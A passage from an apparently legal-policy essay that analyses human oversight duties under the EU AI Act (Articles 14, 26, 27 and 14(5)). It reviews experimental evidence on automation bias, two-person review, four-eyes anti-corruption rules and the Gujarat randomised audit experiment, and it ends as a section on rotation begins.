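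Both sides can cite Article 26(3), which leaves deployers free to organise how they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A city could rely on it to justify setting up a review panel or doing without one. The case for doing without is somewhat stronger, because it would be odd to guarantee this freedom right after Article 26(2) if Article 26(2) implicitly fixed how many people must review a file.

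However, this freedom covers only how the city implements the provider's measures, and the city must still implement them. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational steps to use the system according to its instructions, and Article 13(3)(d) requires those instructions to describe the human oversight measures. If the software company's instructions require a second person to reread 5 percent of confirmed flags each month, the city has to arrange it. An institutional check can therefore become compulsory even though the Act never mentions it.

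Providers may not write such instructions, because requiring monthly sampling would make their products more expensive to use than a competitor's. But a provider that fears a fine for a system nobody can oversee has some reason to pass the work of oversight on to its customers.

Article 27 comes closer to what Laux wants. Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the likely effect on fundamental rights. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. The benefits office must therefore describe the process in which it will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they face and how it will implement human oversight. It must also describe what it will do if the harm occurs, "including the arrangements for internal governance and complaint mechanisms". The office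 then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

This is the only place in the Act where a deployer is expected to describe human oversight, internal governance and complaints together. The wording seems to presuppose that governance and complaint arrangements exist. A deployer that reported having none would have difficulty explaining how it had carried out its assessment.

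But Article 27 sets no standard for the arrangements that must be described. An office could meet this requirement by describing a complaints mailbox that one clerk checks once a week and a manager who reviews her own caseload. The duty also does not apply to most private employers, though a hiring tool can do as much damage as a benefits system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left this list unchanged but made it easier to complete. Deployers may now refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment they prepare under privacy law, where it already covers the same obligation. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, must also produce a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. This will save small cities a good deal of work, but it may also encourage the kind of form-filling that Power warned about, since a caseworker's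 real working conditions are hard to capture in a standard questionnaire.

### Ligue des droits humains

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided on 21 June 2022 what makes human review of automated matches adequate. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A human must review each match individually before the unit passes it on. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

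According to figures before the Court, human review in 2018 and 2019 showed that at least five out of every six people the automated processing identified were false positives. The Court concluded that the system's suitability depended essentially on the human review working properly.

The Court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it strictly. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules. The unit must set objective criteria that allow reviewers to establish whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and whether the automated processing discriminates. It must document the processing, including the human review, so that others can later verify whether it was lawful. The unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority must be able to monitor all this. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court held that the unit could not also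 be the authority that approves disclosure of the data after six months, because a body should not authorise its own requests.

Much of this applies to the benefits office. Software selects people, a large share of the selections may be wrong, and a public employee is supposed to notice the errors. A city that uses a system regulated by EU law must also respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the Court relied. Article 14(2) lists fundamental rights among the things that oversight should protect. A lawyer for someone whose application was wrongly delayed could reasonably argue that human review without criteria or records does not protect those rights.

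There are reasons to be cautious about applying the judgment to Article 14. The Court was interpreting rules on documentation, the data protection officer and outside supervision that the passenger data directive already contained, not deriving them from the words "human review" alone. The directive also lets states screen everyone on a flight, nearly all of whom are under no suspicion, and the Court demanded strict safeguards because it considered this a serious interference with privacy. Checking people who have applied for a payment is probably a lesser interference, and a private employer's hiring tool is even less comparable. Finally, the obligations in the judgment fall on states, whereas Article 14 binds providers.

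The judgment also doesn't require most of what Laux recommends. The Court demanded criteria, records and supervision, but not a second reviewer for each match, staff rotation or experiments to measure how often reviewers make mistakes. Its reasoning should apply fairly well to public bodies whose systems affect fundamental rights, and there it supports guidance for reviewers and a record of their decisions. That support rests on the whole body of rules around human review, so the judgment does little to support the claim that Article 14 contains the checks by itself.

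Laux and Ruschemeier discuss another privacy case, the Court's SCHUFA ruling, in which a lender decided on loans using credit scores calculated by another company. The Court looked at the whole process and asked whether the automated score had been decisive for the outcome, even though a person at the lender had real power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that an organisation can comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The benefits office could therefore have a problem under privacy law even with excellent overseers, because its system holds flagged applications before any caseworker sees them.

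### Why Article 14 probably does not contain the checks

Article 14 belongs to a section headed "Requirements for high-risk AI systems", and most of that section concerns what a provider builds and documents. Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This seems to exclude the risk created by a manager who rewards caseworkers for closing files quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the Act's conformity assessment regime as modelled on EU product safety law, which mainly concerns products.

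The Act's penalties strengthen this point. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines for breaching most operator obligations can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, here the software company. If it required rotation and appeal panels inside the city, the company could be fined because the city had not set up a panel, even though the company has no power over the city's staff. A court would probably avoid that result, since the text allows another reading.

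The Act also deals with most institutional checks in other articles. Deployers must monitor the system's operation under Article 26(5), and providers must collect data about its performance after sale under Article 72. Conformity assessment, complaints to an authority and explanations of individual decisions each have their own article. If Article 14 already required all this, much of the rest would be superfluous. (Some overlap is normal in EU legislation, so the argument is not conclusive.)

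This structure weakens the claim about Article 14, but it is the best evidence for the claim about the Act as a whole. Lawmakers wanted monitoring, complaints and outside supervision, and they wrote articles requiring them.

In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding to Article 14(1) that high-risk AI systems should be designed to allow for "thorough investigation after an incident". Laux thought this amendment would bring investigations after the fact within Article 14 if it were adopted, but he left the question open until the text was final. The adopted Article 14(1), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, does not contain the phrase.

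Lawmakers seem to have moved review after the event out of Article 14 rather than rejected it. The Parliament's other proposed additions to the same paragraph, on overseers' support and authority, reappear in Article 26(2). Investigation reappears in Article 73, which requires providers to investigate serious incidents after reporting them. Article 73 is not equivalent to the Parliament's proposal, though, because a wrongly held benefit claim may never count as a serious incident, and the provider investigates its own system.

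Negotiators settled the final wording in private, so outsiders cannot be certain why they deleted the phrase. The Court of Justice also tends to give drafting history less weight than wording, context and purpose. The deletion is therefore only moderate evidence against the view that Article 14 includes later review, and it reveals very little else.

### Who has to deal with automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this mismatch to product safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product. They note that lawmakers discussed shifting a significant part of oversight to deployers, but that Article 14 does not reflect this.

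Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Articles 14 and 26(2) together, so that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. They call this interpretation possible and, in their view, plausible, and their caution is appropriate because Article 26 does not mention such a duty. Measures within the city's control include training, lighter workloads, more diverse teams, and testing people's susceptibility to bias before assigning them. Only some of these raise awareness. A caseworker with half as many files, for example, may make better decisions without knowing anything more about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore criticise the Act's focus on awareness alone. They argue that if awareness proves insufficient, the requirement of effectiveness should oblige providers and deployers to take proportionate measures that work.

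Naming one bias may also lead a provider to worry only about over-reliance and design a screen that makes overseers doubt the system too much. In the benefits office, caseworkers might then reject correct flags. Lawmakers may have chosen this emphasis deliberately because they minded human errors less than errors that shift power to machines. Laux and Ruschemeier offer this as a possible reconstruction, since the legislative history contains almost no explanation for the choice.

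Enforcement is harder still because awareness is a state of mind. Courts regularly infer states of mind, such as whether a defendant intended to kill, but bias usually becomes visible only across many decisions. If a caseworker confirms one false flag, she may have been biased, or the file may have been misleading. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect enforcement to rely on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of the work. For example, an expert could find from time stamps that the caseworker had confirmed sixty flags in an hour.

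Experts would also disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. A provider treats the system's results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The employer's overseer may still judge it fair because the numbers are small. EU discrimination law, which the overseer must follow, has relied less on statistics and more on context. If the overseer accepts the system's list, it is hard to prove that automation bias was the reason.

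This is a practical argument for institutional checks. If an outsider can enforce a duty only by examining patterns of decisions, the duty is nearly worthless unless somebody keeps records that show those patterns. The Act requires some record-keeping. Article 12 requires logs that help deployers monitor the system's operation, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But logs of what the fraud model did may show nothing about how long the caseworker spent on each file. The office would be wise to record that time, and a regulator might well ask for it, though it does not follow that the Act already requires it.

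### The six principles compared with the final Act

The table compares Laux's principles with the provisions that now come closest to them.

| Laux's principle | Closest provisions in the final Act | Status | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Testing and documentation by the provider (Articles 9 and 11); competent overseers (26(2)); impact assessment for some deployers (27) | Partial | No express duty to test how a deployer's own overseers perform |
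| Periodical mandates | None for overseers or for the bodies that assess systems | Missing | Any fixed term or rotation |
| Collective decisions | Two-person confirmation for remote biometric identification (14(5)) | Partial | Any equivalent for other systems, and possibly for police and border uses |
| Limited competence of institutions | Separate duties for providers, deployers, assessors and market surveillance authorities; access to documents for bodies that protect fundamental rights (77) | Partial | Separation of roles inside the deployer's office |
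| Justiciability and accountability | Complaints (85), explanations (86) and penalties (99) | Partial | A right to have a second person reconsider the decision; liability of overseers |
| Transparency | Information for deployers (13) and affected people (26(11)); public registration of many systems (49) | Partial | Publication of overseers' results |

None of the principles is fully present in the Act, and the five partial matches vary in quality. Transparency is covered fairly well for the benefits office, which must register its use of the system in an EU database along with a summary of its impact assessment. A resident could learn from this that the system exists and roughly how the city assesses its risks, but not how many false flags caseworkers miss.

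The wording matches the principle of limited institutional competence fairly closely. The European Union's amending regulation lets equality bodies and similar authorities obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which may have to request it from the provider or deployer. The two authorities must cooperate but keep their own powers. A body with a different mandate can therefore examine the same evidence, much as Laux wanted. However, the rule does not stop the manager who bought the fraud system from also deciding whether its overseers are any good.

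Articles 8 to 14 don't require rotation, though other parts of the Act contain rules that resemble it. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider, but the Act sets no maximum number of years with one client. The certificates they issue last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, but the same body may renew them. Members of the European Artificial Intelligence Board serve three-year terms, renewable once, but the Board advises and coordinates and doesn't audit products.

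EU lawmakers have already written a rotation rule into another law, the Medical Device Regulation. Under that rule, a lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. The rule will cover some medical AI, but it will not cover the benefits office, whose software company assesses its own system and so has no outside auditor to rotate.

### The best-supported claim

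The wording best supports the institutional reading as a claim about the Act as a whole, but only in a modest form. The Act requires several institutional checks around human oversight, including records, monitoring, outside enforcement and, for public bodies, a written account of governance and complaints arrangements. Most of these are checks on the system or the organisation. Outside biometric identification, none clearly requires a second person to look at how an individual overseer makes decisions.

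Article 14 alone does not support the full institutional reading, because it binds the provider of an AI system rather than the city using it, and lawmakers put most of the relevant checks elsewhere. The Act permits but does not require rotating staff, seeking routine second opinions or publishing test results. Articles 26 and 27 do impose duties on a city, however, so the Act as a whole is more than permissive.

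The Act also imposes a conditional duty, which is stronger than a permission but narrower than a general rule. If an office learns that its caseworkers confirm nearly every false flag, it can hardly maintain that they have the necessary competence and support. The Act then requires the office to fix the failure but lets it choose how. Reviewing the caseworkers' decisions may be the obvious remedy, but the office could also halve the caseload or stop using the system. However, an office that never checks may never learn of the failure. *Ligue des droits humains* gives a court some grounds for rejecting such ignorance as an excuse from a public body.

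The Commission may reduce the uncertainty through its guidelines on applying the Act, which must now cover Article 26 as well as Article 14. It must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities when it writes them. Member states must take the guidelines into account when they set their rules on penalties, although only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. If the guidelines treated sampling of overseers' decisions as part of the "necessary support", the institutional reading would come much closer to being applied in practice, and the Act would not need to be amended.

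Until then, the city's reliance on an excellent caseworker whose work nobody reviews is probably lawful under Articles 14 and 26(2), provided that she has the time and authority she needs. The city must still complete its impact assessment, keep the logs and monitor the system. If it does all that and she is as good as everyone believes, a regulator would struggle to identify a provision the city had breached.

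## Can one person catch the errors, and does a second person help?

Relying on one excellent caseworker may be lawful, but it protects applicants only if she rejects incorrect flags. Experiments suggest that many people in her position would miss a lot of them. A colleague can help, though much depends on how the two divide the work.

### One person checking a machine

Some of the newest evidence is about hiring. Recruiters followed biased AI advice in nine cases out of ten, according to Norton (2026) in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants repeatedly chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Names and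 affiliations signalled each candidate's race, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. Participants could therefore follow a biased recommendation and still choose a qualified person, which makes this kind of bias hard to notice in a single decision.

People also seem to check less after a system has served them well. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises the author's own research on different forms of AI assistance. People relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, as a fraud flag does, than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors.

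The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they thought well of AI in general.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with Article 14 in mind. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 500 people add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan. The researchers used the results to train two AI systems. One, trained for accuracy, came to favour men and Germans. The other, the "fair" system, ignored gender and nationality.

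Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between these people in pairs. The HR staff tried to hire whoever would solve the most sums, and the bankers tried to lend to whoever would repay the most. Some received advice from one of the two systems, and the others received none.

| | Lending: points repaid on a loan of 100 | Hiring: sums solved |
|---|---|---|
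| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals advised by the accuracy-trained system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Always following that system | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals advised by the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Always following that system | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and the AI's advice did not improve their results. They followed even the strongest recommendations only 55 percent of the time, while a coin toss would have matched those recommendations 50 percent of the time. The 55 percent rate is far below the 90 percent in Norton's report and does not look like blind obedience.

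The advice still affected who got chosen. With the accuracy-trained system, the professionals picked Italians less often. Men who had slightly favoured women when choosing alone now favoured men. The fair system removed the gender bias among male professionals, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. On average, the professionals followed the fair system no more than the discriminatory one. They also rated the two as equally fair, although the instructions had explained how each system worked.

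How much people said they relied on the system had no significant relation to how often they followed it. The benefits office therefore could not use its caseworkers' own accounts to find out whether they over-rely on the flags. In later interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

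The experiment is limited because the professionals judged strangers from a few characteristics, for tasks some of them found unfamiliar. A caseworker with bank statements and a telephone has much more to go on. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that oversight should move from individual reviewers to an integrated system, which would include monitoring outcomes and reviewing overrides. This is reasonable, but they did not test such a system, so their results are much better evidence against leaving overseers on their own than for any particular institutional check.

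### When people do improve the result

The usual benchmark for this research is the 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. In-Mind, drawing on this analysis and a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues, adds that where AI exceeds human expertise, joint decisions may still be slightly better than those people make alone, though the Joint Research Centre's professionals showed no such improvement.

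These averages do not show whether an overseer is effective in the sense of Article 14. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together outperform either alone. The meta-analysis measured synergy, whereas Article 14(2) requires only that oversight prevent or minimise risks.

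A reviewer can correct most of a system's wrong flags and still lower its overall accuracy. Suppose the benefits system flags 100 applications for fraud and 30 of the flags are wrong. The caseworker releases 20 of the 30 honest applicants, but also lets 25 fraudulent claims through. The system alone was right about 70 applications, and with her it is right about 65. She has also spared 20 honest people a fraud investigation. Whether that is worth 25 missed frauds is a political judgment, but in a study that measured only accuracy, her review would count as a failure.

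There is also evidence from real offices. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), cited by In-Mind, studied the Allegheny County child-welfare tool that Green criticises. A technical fault had made the tool show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The passenger-screening figures in *Ligue des droits humains* also show that human reviewers rejected at least five out of six automated matches, but they don't show how many false matches the reviewers let through.

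In both cases, the reviewers could consult information beyond the system's output. Child-welfare staff had the caller's account and the family's records, and passenger reviewers could examine why a match occurred. This is probably the most important difference from the hiring experiments, where participants could not look up anything else. Incentives also matter. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task without help and when people have a good reason to scrutinise the output.

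Errors are also easier to catch when they are common. People who search for rare things, such as knives in luggage or tumours in X-rays, miss many of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Airports counter it by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images. A fraud system that improves from one false flag in three to one in fifty would leave fewer honest applicants waiting, but the caseworker might catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

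A caseworker also cannot correct a flag that never appears. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students carry out simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events needing a response. The students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7. But the aid failed to announce six events, and they missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

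Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. A colleague can presumably have the same effect.

### Two people watching together

One of the compliance questions on automation bias in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* is whether more than one person oversees each case. The intuition is that if one person trusts the system too much, another may not.

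Skitka used the same flight simulator to test whether a second person helps, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" flew and pressed the buttons while the "co-pilot" helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, and a second person made no significant difference.

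The pairs did poorly. Someone who misses 1.85 of six events misses about 31 percent. If two people watched independently and either could raise the alarm, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time (0.31 × 0.31), so the pair should have missed about 0.6 events.

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, also found that pairs were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions. People trained about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events that the system did not announce. This is encouraging for Article 14's emphasis on awareness of the bias, at least when the system gives bad advice, but less so when it gives none.

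The pairs may have failed because of diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task because somebody else is responsible too. They may then put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when people know their partner is good at the task, and when the partner's work duplicates their own. All three conditions could easily hold for two people overseeing a fraud-detection system.

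Still, Skitka's experiment did not measure effort, and the co-pilots had sums to do, so loafing may not be the whole explanation. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews studies that measured effort directly. In these studies, people monitoring a simulated chemical plant checked the automated decisions less often in pairs than alone. In one study, two people together did not check a significantly larger share of the decisions than one person did.

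### Checking one after the other

The evidence is better for two people who work in sequence. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Cymek imitated this by asking participants to find a letter E, representing a tumour, hidden in computer images and to ignore the letter F. A tenth of the images contained an E, and a coloured frame put participants under mild time pressure.

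In the first experiment, some of the 60 participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Neither inspector saw the other's marks. Cymek then combined the results of supposed partners, counting a target as found if either had marked it. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, and the pairs found 71 percent. Two independent solo inspectors should have found about 65 percent between them, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

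The second experiment had 57 participants, and this time the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three quarters of the task and then to stop, as if the partner had become tired. The second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. In the final quarter, the pairs still found 67 percent of the targets, compared with 36 percent for people working alone.

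Seeing a colleague's answer therefore reduced the second inspectors' effort relative to the first inspectors', but a second inspection still helped. The second inspectors were not significantly quicker than people working alone. In an earlier study where participants had other tasks at the same time, seeing a reliable partner's decisions reduced the second person's checking much more. A busy benefits office probably resembles that study more than a laboratory experiment with one task.

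Results from real mammography are less clear than the laboratory figures. In some of the studies Cymek reviews, double reading detected slightly more cancers than single reading. One study found no difference, and in another, false alarms outweighed the gain. In a comparison of double reading with and without access to the first reader's result, radiologists detected marginally more cancers when the second reader did not see it, but also raised slightly more false alarms. The case for a second reader is therefore plausible but modest, and somewhat better if the second reader forms a view before seeing the first one's.

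### Can two people be harder to corrupt than one?

Laux expected shared decisions to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence, drawing on Braithwaite's argument that a jury is hard to bribe. Many organisations apply the same thinking through the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision.

Laboratory experiments support the four-eyes principle less than one might expect. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, added the principle to a standard corruption game and found that corrupt behaviour increased. Schikora's analysis of the messages between team members suggested that they were interested in individual profit. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared groups with individuals in China and Germany and found more corruption in groups, both when paying bribes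 and when taking them.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, got a different result when they required two people on the briber's side to agree. The requirement had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The experiments differ in who decided jointly and how often participants played, so they do not establish a general rule. They also concern bribery, whereas the usual problem in a benefits office is more likely to be a target for closing files.

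Braithwaite's argument assumes that some members of the group will refuse to go along with a bad decision. It is weaker when everyone in the group stands to gain from that decision, because they can talk each other into it. If the manager rewards the whole team for closing files quickly, a second caseworker from that team has the same reason to confirm a flag without reading the file. Someone with no stake in how quickly files are closed would be a better check, but this is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested that arrangement.

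### Majorities and vetoes

Whether a second person improves accuracy also depends on the rule for combining people's answers. Suppose three people judge a case by majority vote, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time.

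Two people have no majority when they disagree. Both are right 36 percent of the time, and they disagree 48 percent of the time. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, they will be right in half of those cases, for a total of 60 percent, the same as one person alone. This supports Laux's remark that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgments. If the more confident person were usually right when they disagree, they could do better by following that person, but an office would have to test that.

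Deciding by majority vote among three people also improves accuracy only slightly for three salaries, and only if each person is right more often than chance. If each is right 50 percent of the time, the majority is also right 50 percent of the time, and at 40 percent each, the majority's accuracy falls to 35.2 percent. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose no better than at random, so voting would probably not have helped them much.

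Article 14(5), however, gives each of the two people a veto over a match rather than a vote. Suppose their errors are independent. If each wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches, both will confirm only 4 percent of them. They will also lose some true matches, because if each confirms 90 percent of these, both will confirm only 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9).

The veto is most valuable when most matches are false. In the table, 500 of an assumed 600 matches are false, the same proportion as in the passenger-screening case.

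| Who must confirm | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 90 |
| Two people with independent errors | 20 | 81 |
| Two people, when one false match in ten fools everybody | about 56 | 81 |
| Two people, when the second copies the first | 100 | 90 |

Fewer than half of the matches confirmed by one person are genuine, compared with about 80 percent of those confirmed by two people independently. This is a large improvement, even though, according to Laux, the two-person rule can hardly be meant to improve judgment. Giving each person a veto would make much less sense where missing a true case is the greater danger. For example, it would be unwise to recall a patient only when two radiologists had both seen the tumour.

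The third row shows why independence matters. Some innocent people look very much like the person the police want, and a second person looking at the same two photographs will probably make the same mistake as the first. If 50 of the 500 false matches are like this, each person wrongly confirms those 50 and about 50 of the others. Both will confirm all the lookalikes, but few of the same others. A third or fourth person with the same photographs would hardly help, but someone with different information, such as where the suspect was that day, might.

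Diffusion of responsibility could also weaken the veto, since each person may confirm more readily when someone else must also confirm. If their errors are independent, each person's rate of wrong confirmations would have to rise from 20 to about 45 percent before the pair let through as many false matches as one careful person (0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2). Copying is more dangerous, because a second person who always repeats the first person's answer catches none of the first person's errors.

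The requirement in Article 14(5) that two people "separately" verify and confirm the match is therefore very important. On the most protective reading, neither may see the other's answer before giving their own. The text does not explicitly require this, and a deployer might argue that two successive clicks on the same screen are separate enough. Cymek's results suggest that the protective reading would preserve more of the second person's effort. The two will find it harder to act independently if they are colleagues with the same training, manager and targets, as Recital 73 allows.

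If the benefits office voluntarily adopted a similar veto, fewer honest applicants would face a fraud investigation, provided that the second caseworker judged the file before learning the first one's answer. But the system puts each flagged application on hold before either caseworker sees it, so a second review of every file would make honest applicants wait longer for their money, unless the office released an application as soon as one caseworker rejected the flag.

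## Do independent audits and rotation work?

A second caseworker usually has the same manager and targets as the first. An outside auditor has neither, so an audit seems like a better way to check whether the benefits office misses false flags. But Laux fears that auditors go easy on the clients who choose them. If they do, audits under the institutional reading of Article 14 only add another unreliable person.

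### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of this worry is a two-year field experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

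The rules were strict. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

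The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things about the audits. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

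The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers back-checked some of them near the end. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors under the old system reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, while the researchers found 59 percent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

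The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. In Laux's terms, the misreporting under the old system was mainly a failure of incentives, and more training would probably have done little to reduce it.

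Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference comes from a few extreme readings at plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

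Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the penalties. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them together. There is some evidence that accuracy pay mattered, since the pollution levels auditors reported jumped just as it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. With back-checks alone, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and with random assignment alone, a plant could still pay its auditor on the side. The experiment therefore shows that auditors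 became much more honest when someone checked their work and the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them, but it does not show that checking alone would keep them honest.

### What carries over to AI

A software company that picks its own auditor has much the same reason as a textile plant to prefer a lenient one. The remedy could also be similar. A public authority could assign auditors, pay them from a fund that all providers pay into, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests.

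Such back-checks might be easier for software than for factories. A factory's waste water flows away, and the plant may be running differently by the time the second team arrives. If a provider keeps the version of the system that the auditor tested, a second auditor can run it on the same applications. Both auditors should get the same flags unless the system has some randomness, and a large difference would need explaining.

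The harder problem is that fairness often has no agreed value, whereas anyone with the right equipment can measure a pollutant's concentration. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 applicants for sickness benefit, with 100 fraudulent applicants in the first and 20 in the second. In both, the system flags 80 percent of fraudulent applications and 5 percent of honest ones.

| | First district | Second district |
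|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Honest applications flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of honest applicants flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 75% |

One auditor reports that the system is fair because honest applicants are equally likely to be flagged in both districts. Another reports that it is unfair because a flag in the second district is about twice as likely to be wrong. A back-check would confirm both sets of figures, so paying auditors for accuracy would mean paying them for using the back-checker's preferred definition of fairness.

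A regulator could choose the definition in advance, as Gujarat's did with its pollution limits. Auditors would then have something definite to report, though providers would also know which number to improve. Other questions, such as how many planted false flags caseworkers reject, don't require the regulator to choose a definition. An audit scheme modelled on Gujarat's should probably start with those questions.

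Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat's regulator already had a record of punishing plants, and the authorities enforcing the AI Act have yet to build a similar one.

### Does rotation help?

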